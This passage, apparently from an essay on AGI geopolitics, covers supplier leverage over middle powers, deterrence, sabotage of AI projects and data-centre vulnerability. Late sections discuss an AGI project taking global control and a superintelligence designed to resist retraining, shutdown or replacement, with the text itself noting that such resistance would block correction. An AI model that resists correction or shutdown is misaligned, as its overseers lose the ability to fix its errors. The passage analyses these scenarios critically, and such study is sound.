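The guarantee that a buyer will be no worse off than if it refused is also weak, because the hegemon can make refusing worse. Each buyer takes everyone else's choices as given, but the hegemon can influence those choices. If it persuades many foreign firms to rely more on American banks, any single firm finds it harder to do without them. The hegemon can also weaken a rival in countries it cannot pressure directly. For example, the United States pressed European firms to stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In the model, this lowers adoption in those other countries too, because the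 equipment is more useful to each buyer when others use it.

### A worked example

Suppose a state produces 100 with access to frontier AI and 70 with an open-weight model, and supplying the AI costs nothing. The supplier makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and cuts the state off if it refuses, a threat that Clayton and colleagues add in an appendix. The supplier can demand at most 100 minus what the state could produce without frontier AI, which is 30 if the state can fall back on the open-weight model.

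| Situation | Best alternative | Largest demand |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, open-weight model worth 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Second supplier, equally good, free to switch | 100 | 0 |
| Second supplier, switching costs 10 | 90 | 10 |
| One supplier, open-weight model worth 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Two suppliers that divide the market between them | 70 | 30 |

The demand could be for a payment or for a concession that is equally bad for the state. A second supplier helps a state only if it is willing to supply that state. If the United States and China compete for every country, each country can use one's offer to bargain with the other. If each keeps out of the other's sphere, every state has only one available supplier even though two exist, and the demand goes back to 30.

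Switching costs can also leave a state worse off than if it had never bought frontier AI. Suppose a single supplier offers a frontier model worth 100 to the state, and an open-weight model is worth 70. Once the state has rebuilt its hospitals and tax office around the frontier model, switching to the open-weight one costs 10. Refusing the supplier's terms would then leave the state with 60, so the supplier can demand up to 40. If the open-weight model were worth 95, the same switching cost would raise the largest possible demand from 5 to 15. A state that expects this should insist on portable data and software before it signs, while refusing would still leave it with 70.

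If two American companies bid their prices down to nothing, the foreign state keeps the full 100. But it would still lose 30 if the US government ordered both companies to stop, so the government can demand concessions worth up to 30. If a monopolist were already charging 25, the state would have only 5 left to lose. Forethought advises middle powers to adopt frontier AI widely, because this would make cutting them off more expensive for AI companies. It would, but a company loses only what the customer pays. If a state pays 5 for a service worth 30 and the service stops, the state loses 25 and the company loses 5. Wide adoption will therefore deter a company that cares about revenue much better than a government that wants some other concession, such as a naval base.

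States might get better terms by bargaining together. Suppose the frontier supplier's system is worth 100 to each state, while a shared alternative is worth 90 to each member if ten states use it but only 70 to a state left alone with it. If the ten stay together, the supplier can demand no more than 10 from each. If it signs up nine of them one at a time, it can demand 30 from the tenth, whose alternative is now worth only 70. The nine may also get worse terms at the next renewal, because they no longer have a shared system to return to.

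All these figures assume that the supplier's side has nothing to lose. If the two sides instead split the gains from an agreement equally, the state with an alternative worth 70 pays 15. If that state also makes chipmaking machines whose loss would cost the supplier's country 30, an agreement is worth 60 in total. Each side should then end up 30 better off than without an agreement, which means the state pays nothing. If the loss would be 50, the supplier's country pays the state 10.

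According to the blogger guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, Judith Dada proposed in *The Economist* that middle powers pool such chokepoints. Her list includes Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and energy from Canada and Norway. Pooling lets them threaten a larger loss if the leader could manage without any one of these but not without several at once. If the Dutch machines are already indispensable, the Netherlands can do as much damage alone, and its reason to join would be that a group can better withstand American retaliation. guywj notes that the United States might respond by picking off the members one by one.

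### Who keeps the gains

Davidson expects robots to be built in German factories, but that alone would not determine who gets the profits. He is fairly hopeful about Germany's share, because AI creates value only in combination with other things, such as factories, experts' knowledge, supplier relationships and trusted brands, and their owners can claim part of that value. Makers of general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small part of the value, and several AI companies with similar products would undercut one another. But Davidson concedes that if there were only one American AI company, it might charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains.

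He also asks whether American companies could gradually buy up the world's physical capital. In a hypothetical example, a German plant sells goods worth 100 and pays 30 for American AI services, 20 to its workers and 50 to its owners. If the workers and owners are all German, Germans earn 70. If Americans buy 80% of the plant, Germans earn 30. If robots then replace the workers and their 20 goes to the owners, Germans earn 14. The plant adds 70 to German GDP in all three cases because GDP counts production within a country, regardless of who receives the income.

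If the former owners had put the money from the sale into shares in AI companies, Germany could keep its income through those shares. Forethought suggests that middle powers invest very large sums in these companies in return for guaranteed access. Germany and the United States would then each hold property in the other's jurisdiction. Germany could tax or seize an American-owned plant, and the United States could freeze German shareholdings. A German government would hesitate to tax or seize the plant if its hospitals also ran on American models.

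Leicht proposes that European manufacturers supply industrial data and expertise while American developers supply the models, and expects each side to need the other too much to cheat it. More generally, Leicht argues in *Forging a Pax Silica* that neither shared values nor strategic logic has kept the Western alliance steady, and that the alliance needs "hard leverage and mutual dependency". In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) replies that the proposal gets the incentives wrong, because whoever controls the combined system will take the value. She calls the result "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory", and says that Europe must build its own computing and software.

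Whether Caffarra or Leicht is right depends on which side could more easily leave the partnership after a few years. A manufacturer that has redesigned its production around one model would face a high switching cost, while the AI company may have learned enough from the factory's data to serve a competitor. In that case Caffarra is right, and the manufacturer's leverage shrinks as the partnership succeeds. Leicht's view is stronger where the manufacturer's scarce asset is a physical plant or a skill that the data do not capture, or where the contract stops the AI company from reusing what it learns. Caffarra argues from incentives and Europe's experience with cloud computing, but neither Caffarra nor Leicht has measured how industrial partnerships divide the gains.

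A home-grown system can help a state even if it doesn't match the frontier. If it raised the value of the state's alternative from 70 to 85, the most a supplier could demand would fall from 30 to 15, even if nobody ever used the system. The state would then be justified in spending up to 15 a year on it, provided that the supplier would otherwise have demanded the full 30. Brookings recommends concentrating on AI for critical infrastructure, transport, health care and similar fields, where buyers care more about control than cost.

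### If the leader no longer needs anyone

Davidson, Leicht and Caffarra all discuss a world in which the leader still wants something from abroad, but after AGI it might not. Rich countries import goods partly because foreign workers make them more cheaply. If a robot could do a worker's job for $1,000 a year, no employer would pay a foreign worker more than that for the same output, and the leader would lose little by ending the trade. It would also need foreign customers less once its own economy was large enough to pay for developing new models.

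Comparative advantage is the standard argument that even a country better at producing everything gains by specialising in what it does best and importing the rest. Some trade therefore remains worthwhile, but bargaining power depends on how much each side would lose if trade stopped. A leader that gained 0.1% of its income from trade with France could threaten to stop at almost no cost to itself.

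Land, minerals and existing factories would keep their value longer than labour, because AGI cannot produce more of them immediately. How long factories gave other countries leverage would depend on how fast the leader could build its own. A leader that started with a quarter of the world's factories and doubled its stock every year would have as many after two years as the whole world had at the start. If each doubling took ten years, reaching that point would take twenty. Some inputs, such as the most advanced lithography machines, might delay the leader for longer than their share of the world's capital would suggest.

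A middle power that sends chips to the United States in exchange for access to frontier AI might lose that access as soon as the United States can make the chips itself. Forethought expects middle powers' leverage to decline the longer they wait. It also relays a drastic idea from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, to install kill switches that would let allies disable American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The United States seems unlikely to accept this unless it badly needs the chips, so allies would have to ask early.

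### Would a dominant coalition turn on its own members?

Davidson considers a reason why countries might choose not to exclude others from trade. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. If growth is fast enough, any 51 of them can trade only among themselves and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer that no group start excluding others.

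If the process continues, the group shrinks from 26 to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, who cannot exclude each other because neither has a majority. Members who foresee this would stop it earlier. A group of three equals is unstable because any two can drop the third. Four are safe because a breakaway would need three members, and one of those three would be dropped next and so has reason to refuse. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are safe. Among 100 far-sighted equals, then, fear of the precedent makes the winning group larger, but 64 could still exclude the other 36 and stay together.

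Real economies differ greatly in size, which makes the allies' position worse. The bloc in Davidson's calculation produces 50.5% of world output, of which the United States contributes 25 percentage points. With any one partner, even Australia with its 1.5 points, the United States would have a majority within the bloc and could outgrow the rest. The other members could outgrow the United States only if they all joined together, because their combined share is just 25.5 points. If AI raised the American share further, they would lose even that option.

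Davidson gives four reasons why the fear of being next might not restrain anyone. Members of the dominant group might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as liberal democracy, that no smaller faction could use to justify a further split. AI might let them make binding promises. And if the group is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away. He finds the arguments about ideology and government power most convincing. The argument about government power applies when the group is just the United States or just China, so the fear of being next is mainly a reason for allies to hesitate before helping either one outgrow everybody else. A dominant state may also not want to exclude its allies if it can earn more by keeping them as customers.

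### What poorer countries stand to lose

Many developing countries have neither chokepoints nor advanced factories. They export goods made with cheap labour, or natural resources. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how AI could make such countries poorer in absolute terms while the world as a whole gets richer. In one of their models, capital K and labour L produce world output Y:

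Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Labour receives a share 1 − α of output. Automation raises α by shifting some tasks from workers to machines, so labour's share falls. Output still rises if capital is plentiful enough to make the new technology worth using.

Suppose there are 3 units of capital per worker and automation raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker rises 12%, from 1.55 to 1.73. Labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, and its income per worker falls 7%, from 0.93 to 0.87. A country that owns no capital and lives by exporting what its workers make becomes 7% poorer. With 10 units of capital per worker, the same change raises labour's income by 5%, because the increase in output outweighs the smaller share. Labour gains from the change only if there are more than about 6 units of capital per worker.

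Korinek and Stiglitz describe the loss as a fall in the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. The country gets less food for its textiles than before. Within one country, a government can tax those who gain from automation and compensate those who lose. No institution can do this between countries on the necessary scale. A dominant state could choose to compensate the poorer states in its sphere, but they would then depend on it for that income too.

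These are short-run results. Higher returns encourage investment in capital, and in the version with only capital and labour, workers normally end up better off. They may not if a third input is scarce. When machines are perfect substitutes for workers and natural resources are limited, all the long-run gains from higher productivity go to the owners of the resources. This case is the closest to AGI with robots, and it would favour countries with minerals over countries with only workers, unless AI also reduced the need for minerals. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI that reduced the need for oil could hurt oil exporters in the same way that automation hurts textile exporters.

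Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), economists at the International Monetary Fund, reach a milder conclusion about present-day AI in *The Global Impact of AI*. They simulate ten years of growth in a model that divides the world into regions and each region's economy into three sectors. They scale a benchmark productivity gain from AI for each region by three factors: exposure (the share of jobs that AI can strongly affect), preparedness (an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation) and access to the technology. In the sector that covers construction and most services, exposure is 0.43 in China and 0.67 in the United States, while preparedness is 0.64 and 0.77. Multiplying exposure by preparedness gives China a productivity gain a little over half the American one in that sector.

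With full access for everyone, Cerutti and colleagues estimate that AI would raise GDP after ten years by the following percentages:

| Region | High productivity growth | Low productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
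| Other emerging economies, mostly in Asia | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Rest of the world | 2.2 | 0.7 |

All countries gain, and although the American gain is twice that of low-income countries, American GDP relative to theirs rises by less than 3% in a decade. In a second scenario, low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have limited access to chips and other AI technology, which halves their productivity gains. Their GDP gains fall by about one percentage point on average, and the effect on American growth is then more than three times the effect on growth in low-income countries. Raising their preparedness to the level of the best performers among their peers narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

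Other research on present-day AI also suggests that richer countries will gain more. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that advanced economies gain more in the short run because they have more knowledge-intensive industries and are better prepared. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide (2025)* warns that poorer countries may benefit less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. According to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy*, the World Trade Organization projects that AI will raise world GDP significantly by 2040 but may widen the gap between countries.

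The IMF simulations could hardly have produced the losses that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. Cerutti and colleagues model AI as a rise in each region's productivity, without distinguishing between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. They mention an earlier model in which robots replace unskilled labour and GDP in developing countries can fall. Their own model has no unemployment and no foreign ownership of companies, so it cannot show a Kenyan company's profits going to an American firm that owns it.

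Even so, the limited-access scenario roughly indicates how much a supplier of present-day AI could demand. If halved access costs an emerging economy about 1% of GDP, its government should be willing to give up about that much to restore full access. Losing the whole benefit of AI would cost the economy around 3%, which is still too little to make its government accept a naval base that it would pay 5% to avoid. A threat to cut off AGI would change the government's answer only if AGI were worth considerably more to the economy than Cerutti and colleagues estimate for today's AI, and the alternatives were poor.

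## Military arguments: whether weaker states could still refuse

A state that could cope with losing access to frontier AI might still give in to a threat of force. For most of history, large economies could pay for that force, so economically weak states often became politically subordinate. Nuclear weapons weakened that connection, and much of the debate about military power after AGI is about whether AGI would restore it.

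### What balance-of-power theory predicts

Balance-of-power theory starts from the fact that no higher authority protects states. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states therefore put survival first and tend to resist the strongest among them, by arming or by forming alliances. He thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows its rival and can answer the rival's growth by its own efforts. With five or six great powers, a government may misjudge who will side with whom, leave the fighting to others, or follow a reckless ally into war.

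This stability does little for the allies, because an ally that adds hardly anything to a superpower's strength cannot influence its decisions. If AI widened the gap between the top two states and everyone else, each ally would add still less, and Waltz's theory would predict two blocs with weak members.

William Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), argued that once one state is far enough ahead, others stop balancing against it. After the Cold War, the American lead was so large that no likely coalition could match it, and other major states had more to gain from good relations with Washington than from opposing it.

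The two theories differ most about a state whose lead is growing. A leader with 40% of world output faces a possible coalition with 60%, so resistance makes sense. If AI raised the leader's share to 72%, the figure Davidson's growth argument gives for the United States, everyone else would have 28%. Wohlforth's theory would then predict that most of them would give in. A slow rise would leave years to form the coalition, but an intelligence explosion might leave only months. Governments might also waste those months. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction if they lack concrete evidence of it.

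### From the first AGI project to a world government

A decisive strategic advantage would make balancing pointless. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe one way to gain it in Forethought's note on AGI and world government. The first project to build AGI must decide whom the system obeys. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve changes to the system's rules. If an intelligence explosion then turned AGI into superintelligence, the board would control that too. The project might automate 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and sabotage any competing project. Other governments would keep only as much power as the board chose to leave them. MacAskill and Hadshar call these abilities speculative but plausible.

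A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government has far more force and can monitor it or take it over. A government project has no such authority above it. A consortium of governments would be even harder for outsiders to stop, since it might include the whole semiconductor supply chain, leaving outsiders no parts to withhold.

MacAskill and Hadshar nonetheless think this scenario strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies, because if one member turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They would fix each member's votes in advance, so that no country could take over by creating millions of digital citizens. They would also give larger countries more votes, because with one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. The coalition would give countries outside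 it large benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, partly so that they would not steal the model or attack.

A middle power would be safer with a fixed vote in such a coalition than with a promise from a single patron. But Washington would have to offer that vote, and it has the most reason to do so while it still needs partners. Disarming every other state without bloodshed is the most doubtful step on the route, because some of them have nuclear weapons.

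### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI

Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after suffering an attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider it a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that it would outlast AGI's arrival.

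Following Thomas Schelling, Fearon says that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, 2% of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, has not persuaded the Kim government to give them up. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer one.

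To end this protection, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a state's weapons before it could use them, or intercept nearly all of those it launched.

AI might help an attacker find submarines and mobile launchers, but finding most of them is not enough. Suppose a state has 50 weapons, and an attack has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To raise that to 95%, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance per weapon. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate its chances. The defender can also add decoys or move its submarines, even into large inland lakes. Fearon draws on a 2023 book on AI and nuclear warfare by Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any possible computer.

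The calculation changes if all 50 weapons can fail together, as they might if a cyber operation disabled the state's command system. This makes cyber operations look more dangerous than better submarine hunting. Fearon replies that governments already keep nuclear systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them further. The paralysis would also be temporary, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before it ended. That time limit is less reassuring if the attacker has prepared both the cyber operation and the next step in advance.

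Fearon thinks missile defence faces even worse obstacles. The other side can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons by other means. Russia has developed new delivery systems, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences.

Fearon concedes that AI able to control people's minds would defeat his argument, though he thinks this fanciful. Rendall and colleagues concede more, suggesting that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but an attacker would need confidence too. A leader who was 90% sure that a disarming strike would work would still be accepting a one-in-ten chance of losing cities, for something the leader could probably get through economic pressure.

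A deterrent can also cause trouble if its owner merely fears that it will fail. Rendall and colleagues warn that such fears could make states quick to fire in a crisis, and that weaker states might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

Even if Fearon is right, only nine states have nuclear weapons, including the middle powers France, India and the United Kingdom. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, which would hardly help them refuse an American demand. Britain also depends partly on the United States, because its submarines carry missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy. More states might build nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks AGI could make that easier.

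### What deterrence does not cover

The comparison with an auction also explains why nuclear weapons help less against economic pressure. A government facing conquest can credibly threaten nuclear war, but one facing the loss of 2% of its income cannot. A dominant state could therefore take a great deal in small steps. Twenty-five successive losses of 2% would cut a country's income by about 40%, yet no single loss would justify a nuclear threat. The country could announce that it would treat a complete cut-off of AI as an attack, but the supplier could cut off almost all access instead.

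Military dependence can build up just as gradually. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier's government could have an AI service slowed down or made less accurate while the company plausibly denied it. A delay of 200 milliseconds in a targeting system could make a strike fail. India already depends on France in a milder way. France withheld important source code for the Rafale fighters it sold to India, so India needs French authorisation to fit its own weapons to them.

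A state that avoids foreign AI for this reason may fall behind militarily. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* presents this as a choice between dependency and weakness. A nuclear power could tolerate some weakness in its conventional forces and still be safe from conquest, but it might lose disputed border land. Fearon expects that the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield could seize territory that the other side would not risk nuclear war to keep.

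### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that cannot protect itself might back one of the superpowers and hope for the best. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The paper assumes rapid AI progress and no international agreement to prevent dangerous AI. The superpowers then race to superintelligence, and the race ends with one of them dominating the world, with a laggard starting a war to avoid defeat, or with humans losing control of AI. The wager pays off only if four things happen:

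1. The patron is the first to achieve overwhelming AI capabilities.
2. It keeps control of its AI.
3. It avoids a devastating war with its rivals.
4. It respects its ally's sovereignty afterwards, when nobody can force it to.

If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the wager would succeed 24% of the time. But the wager only has to be better than neutrality, and a neutral country would also face the dangers of war and runaway AI, so only the first and last conditions affect the comparison.

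Suppose there is no war or loss of control, and the patron has a 60% chance of winning the race. If the patron wins, there is a 50% chance that it respects an ally's sovereignty and a 30% chance that it respects a neutral country's. If the rival wins, there is a 10% chance that it respects the sovereignty of the patron's ally and a 30% chance that it respects the neutral country's. Overall, the ally has a 34% chance of keeping its sovereignty and the neutral country has a 30% chance. On these invented figures, allying with the patron is barely worthwhile, and it is worse than staying neutral if the patron's chance of winning falls below 50%.

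An ally can improve its position by bargaining before the race is over. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for American models and investment in data centres, and used its money, energy and location to get good terms. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". This status may last only as long as the United States wants what the Emirates have. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers will replace even the chip industries of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea within a few years.

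The paper also gives reasons to doubt that a middle power could use nuclear weapons to stop a superpower's AI programme. The red line would be unclear, and a nuclear strike could not be undone. Fearon thinks states can take smaller steps, such as running a limited risk of escalation. His argument works better for an invasion, which everyone can see, than for a training run that may or may not be about to produce superintelligence.

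### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seems about to give its owner dominance, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The most important trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to the main criticisms. It argues that rivals would be tempted to sabotage such projects anyway, and that inspections, talks about red lines and a ladder of increasingly severe responses would make the temptation less dangerous.

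Several critics doubt that a state would know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) holds that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right about the second point, but MAIM adds the risk that a state will misread its rival's progress and carry out its threat of sabotage.

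Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, because giving up loses it about as much as having the project destroyed. Suppose success would be worth 100, an attempt takes resources worth 10, and sabotage works 80% of the time. The attempt is still worth 20 − 10 = 10, while giving up is worth nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend resources on protecting its project, and that its reaction to early warnings would reveal its intentions. In the example, if protection took resources worth another 15, the attempt would be worth −5, and the state would do better to give up. But if the protection also cut the success rate of sabotage to 50%, the attempt would be worth 25.

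Some RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, much as some Cold War developments stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which needs each side's projects to remain vulnerable. It is the better approach if no lead would be decisive, because it removes the reward for striking first, but if a lead would be decisive, it protects the leader's bid for dominance.

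MAIM would mainly protect states that could carry out the threat and survive the response, such as the United States, China and perhaps Russia. It is therefore more likely to preserve two or three independent powers than a dozen. Other countries would benefit indirectly, because slowing the leader would give them more time to copy its AI.

### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon designs each region to survive the loss of one group of data centres, but the strikes disabled two of the three groups in the Emirates. Banks, payment firms and a delivery service reported disruptions.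 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it served the US military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

The Amazon data centers Iran struck had guards, fences and cameras, which can stop intruders but not missiles (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Amazon facilities in both countries were still offline in mid-September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). BenLurkin's 2026 repost of the same story adds that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for a planned 5-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, although officials had announced it as the first tenant.

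Iran, which had no frontier models of its own, had put an American company's computers out of action for months. That supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are easy to attack. But these were ordinary cloud facilities close to Iran, in countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war with the United States. An attack on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would hit a nuclear power's own territory. The strikes also caused only local disruption, because customers could move their work to other regions.

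Attacks on data centres could disrupt the training of new models more than the use of existing ones. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A frontier model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Destroying the largest sites could therefore delay the next model for a long time, while copies of the current one kept running elsewhere. The Gulf strikes suggest that a country that hosts American data centres to gain influence in Washington may also be attacked by America's enemies.

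### Two ways to bind a dominant state

If data centres are vulnerable, allies that trade their chips for frontier AI could ask for that vulnerability as a guarantee of the deal. Either the kill switches in Davidson's Forethought essay on middle powers or putting American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, would serve this purpose.

Suppose breaking the deal is worth 30 to the United States and the data centres are worth 50. If it sees a 70% chance that the allies would use the switches, its expected loss is 35 and it keeps the deal. If it has secretly built half its capacity elsewhere, the expected loss falls to 17.5 and it breaks the deal. The allies would therefore need to know where nearly all American compute was. They might also hesitate if the United States merely reduced their access, because using the switches would end whatever service they had left. An enemy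 that gained control of the switches could also use them.

The essay's other safeguard is a superintelligence that refuses to help subdue other states. A later government could change an ordinary rule in the AI's instructions, so a binding refusal would have to survive new laws and attempts to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a more powerful one or destroy its data centres. Foreign governments could not confirm this by inspecting the AI's training. They would have to judge whether the AI could defeat its own government, which Davidson compares to working out who would win a civil war. If the designers had made a mistake, the AI's ability to resist change would also prevent anyone from correcting it.

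He expects any such transfer of control to happen gradually, with no clear point after which humans could no longer reverse it. In the meantime, he advises middle powers to press for more modest commitments, such as letting them see the rules that govern powerful AI in the US government and making military AI obey international law. These commitments would not bind a determined president, but they might make violations easier to notice.

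A superintelligence that refused to attack anyone would protect Japan or Brazil roughly as nuclear weapons protect France. It would prevent conquest but, like those weapons, would not stop the United States from withholding technology. Davidson suggests that the AI could also guarantee other countries equal access to frontier AI. Washington would then give up its main source of economic pressure as well as the option of conquest, which it may not want anyway.

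### Whether several armed powers would be stable

According to Forethought, the main drawbacks of keeping more states powerful are war, extreme competition and the difficulty of controlling weapons that favour attackers. The risk of war rises partly because the number of pairs that could fight grows from one with two powers to 21 with seven. If every pair had a 0.1% chance of a major war each year, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be about 5% with two powers and 65% with seven. But the risk varies between real pairs. India and Brazil have little to fight over, and a world with only two powers might concentrate all its hostility in one pair. If that pair's annual risk were 2.1%, a major war would be equally likely in both worlds.

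AI could raise the risk of war between each pair of states. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may both believe they would win. Uneven growth could also lead a declining state to fight before it falls further behind. Fearon sees some effects that would lower the risk. Better surveillance and targeting should favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. A government might also be less willing to start a complicated operation if it fears that an enemy has secretly penetrated its systems.

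He worries more about individuals and small groups. If AGI let anyone design a deadly, infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Governments share an interest in preventing this, but a government that failed to enforce controls could endanger all the others. With more powers, enforcement could fail in more places.

Contributors to the same volume disagree about racing. Sarah Kreps thinks a fast, transparent race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Governments might also decide not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest.

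Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a joint halt at 0 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If everyone else halts, racing alone is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%. Above that, the government prefers to halt as long as it trusts the others to do the same. But if one rival carries on, the catastrophe may happen anyway, so the government may prefer to race rather than lose. This trust is harder to secure among seven powers than between two, because each must trust six others instead of one, and a single defector can restart the race.

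One dominant state would be a single point of failure, even though these dangers might seem to favour having one. Forethought notes that if the United States dominated the world and its political system failed, the failure would be global. Several democracies could also try out different institutions and pressure the United States to remain democratic. A world of several powers could recover from one government's collapse into tyranny, unless the powers had already fought a nuclear war.

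## Historical evidence on technological leads and dependent states

Davidson uses Britain's industrial rise to estimate how large the leading AI economy could become, and Japan's and China's growth to argue that others could catch up. Both comparisons can be checked against the historical record, which also shows why strong states have kept weaker ones dependent. The record's main limitation is that every past leader still needed human workers.

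### Britain's lead

The economist Angus Maddison (2003), in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, estimated countries' shares of world output over two thousand years. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Country | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
| Germany | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
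| Japan | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| China | 24.9 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| India | 24.4 | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

Davidson writes in an essay for Forethought that Britain's share of world GDP grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, but his footnote dates the rise from 1500 to 1900. Maddison's estimates support an eightfold rise over that longer period. They don't support crediting all of it to industry, because Britain's share had already grown two and a half times by 1700, before the country had factories.

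Between 1700 and 1870, British output relative to the rest of the world's rose by a factor of about 3.3. If American output rose by that factor relative to the rest of the world's, instead of by eight, the United States would go from 25% of world output to 53%, just past the 50% threshold, rather than to 72%. China would go from 20% to 45%, short of the threshold, rather than to two thirds. Maddison warned that his figures before 1820 contain more conjecture, so the historical baselines are also uncertain.

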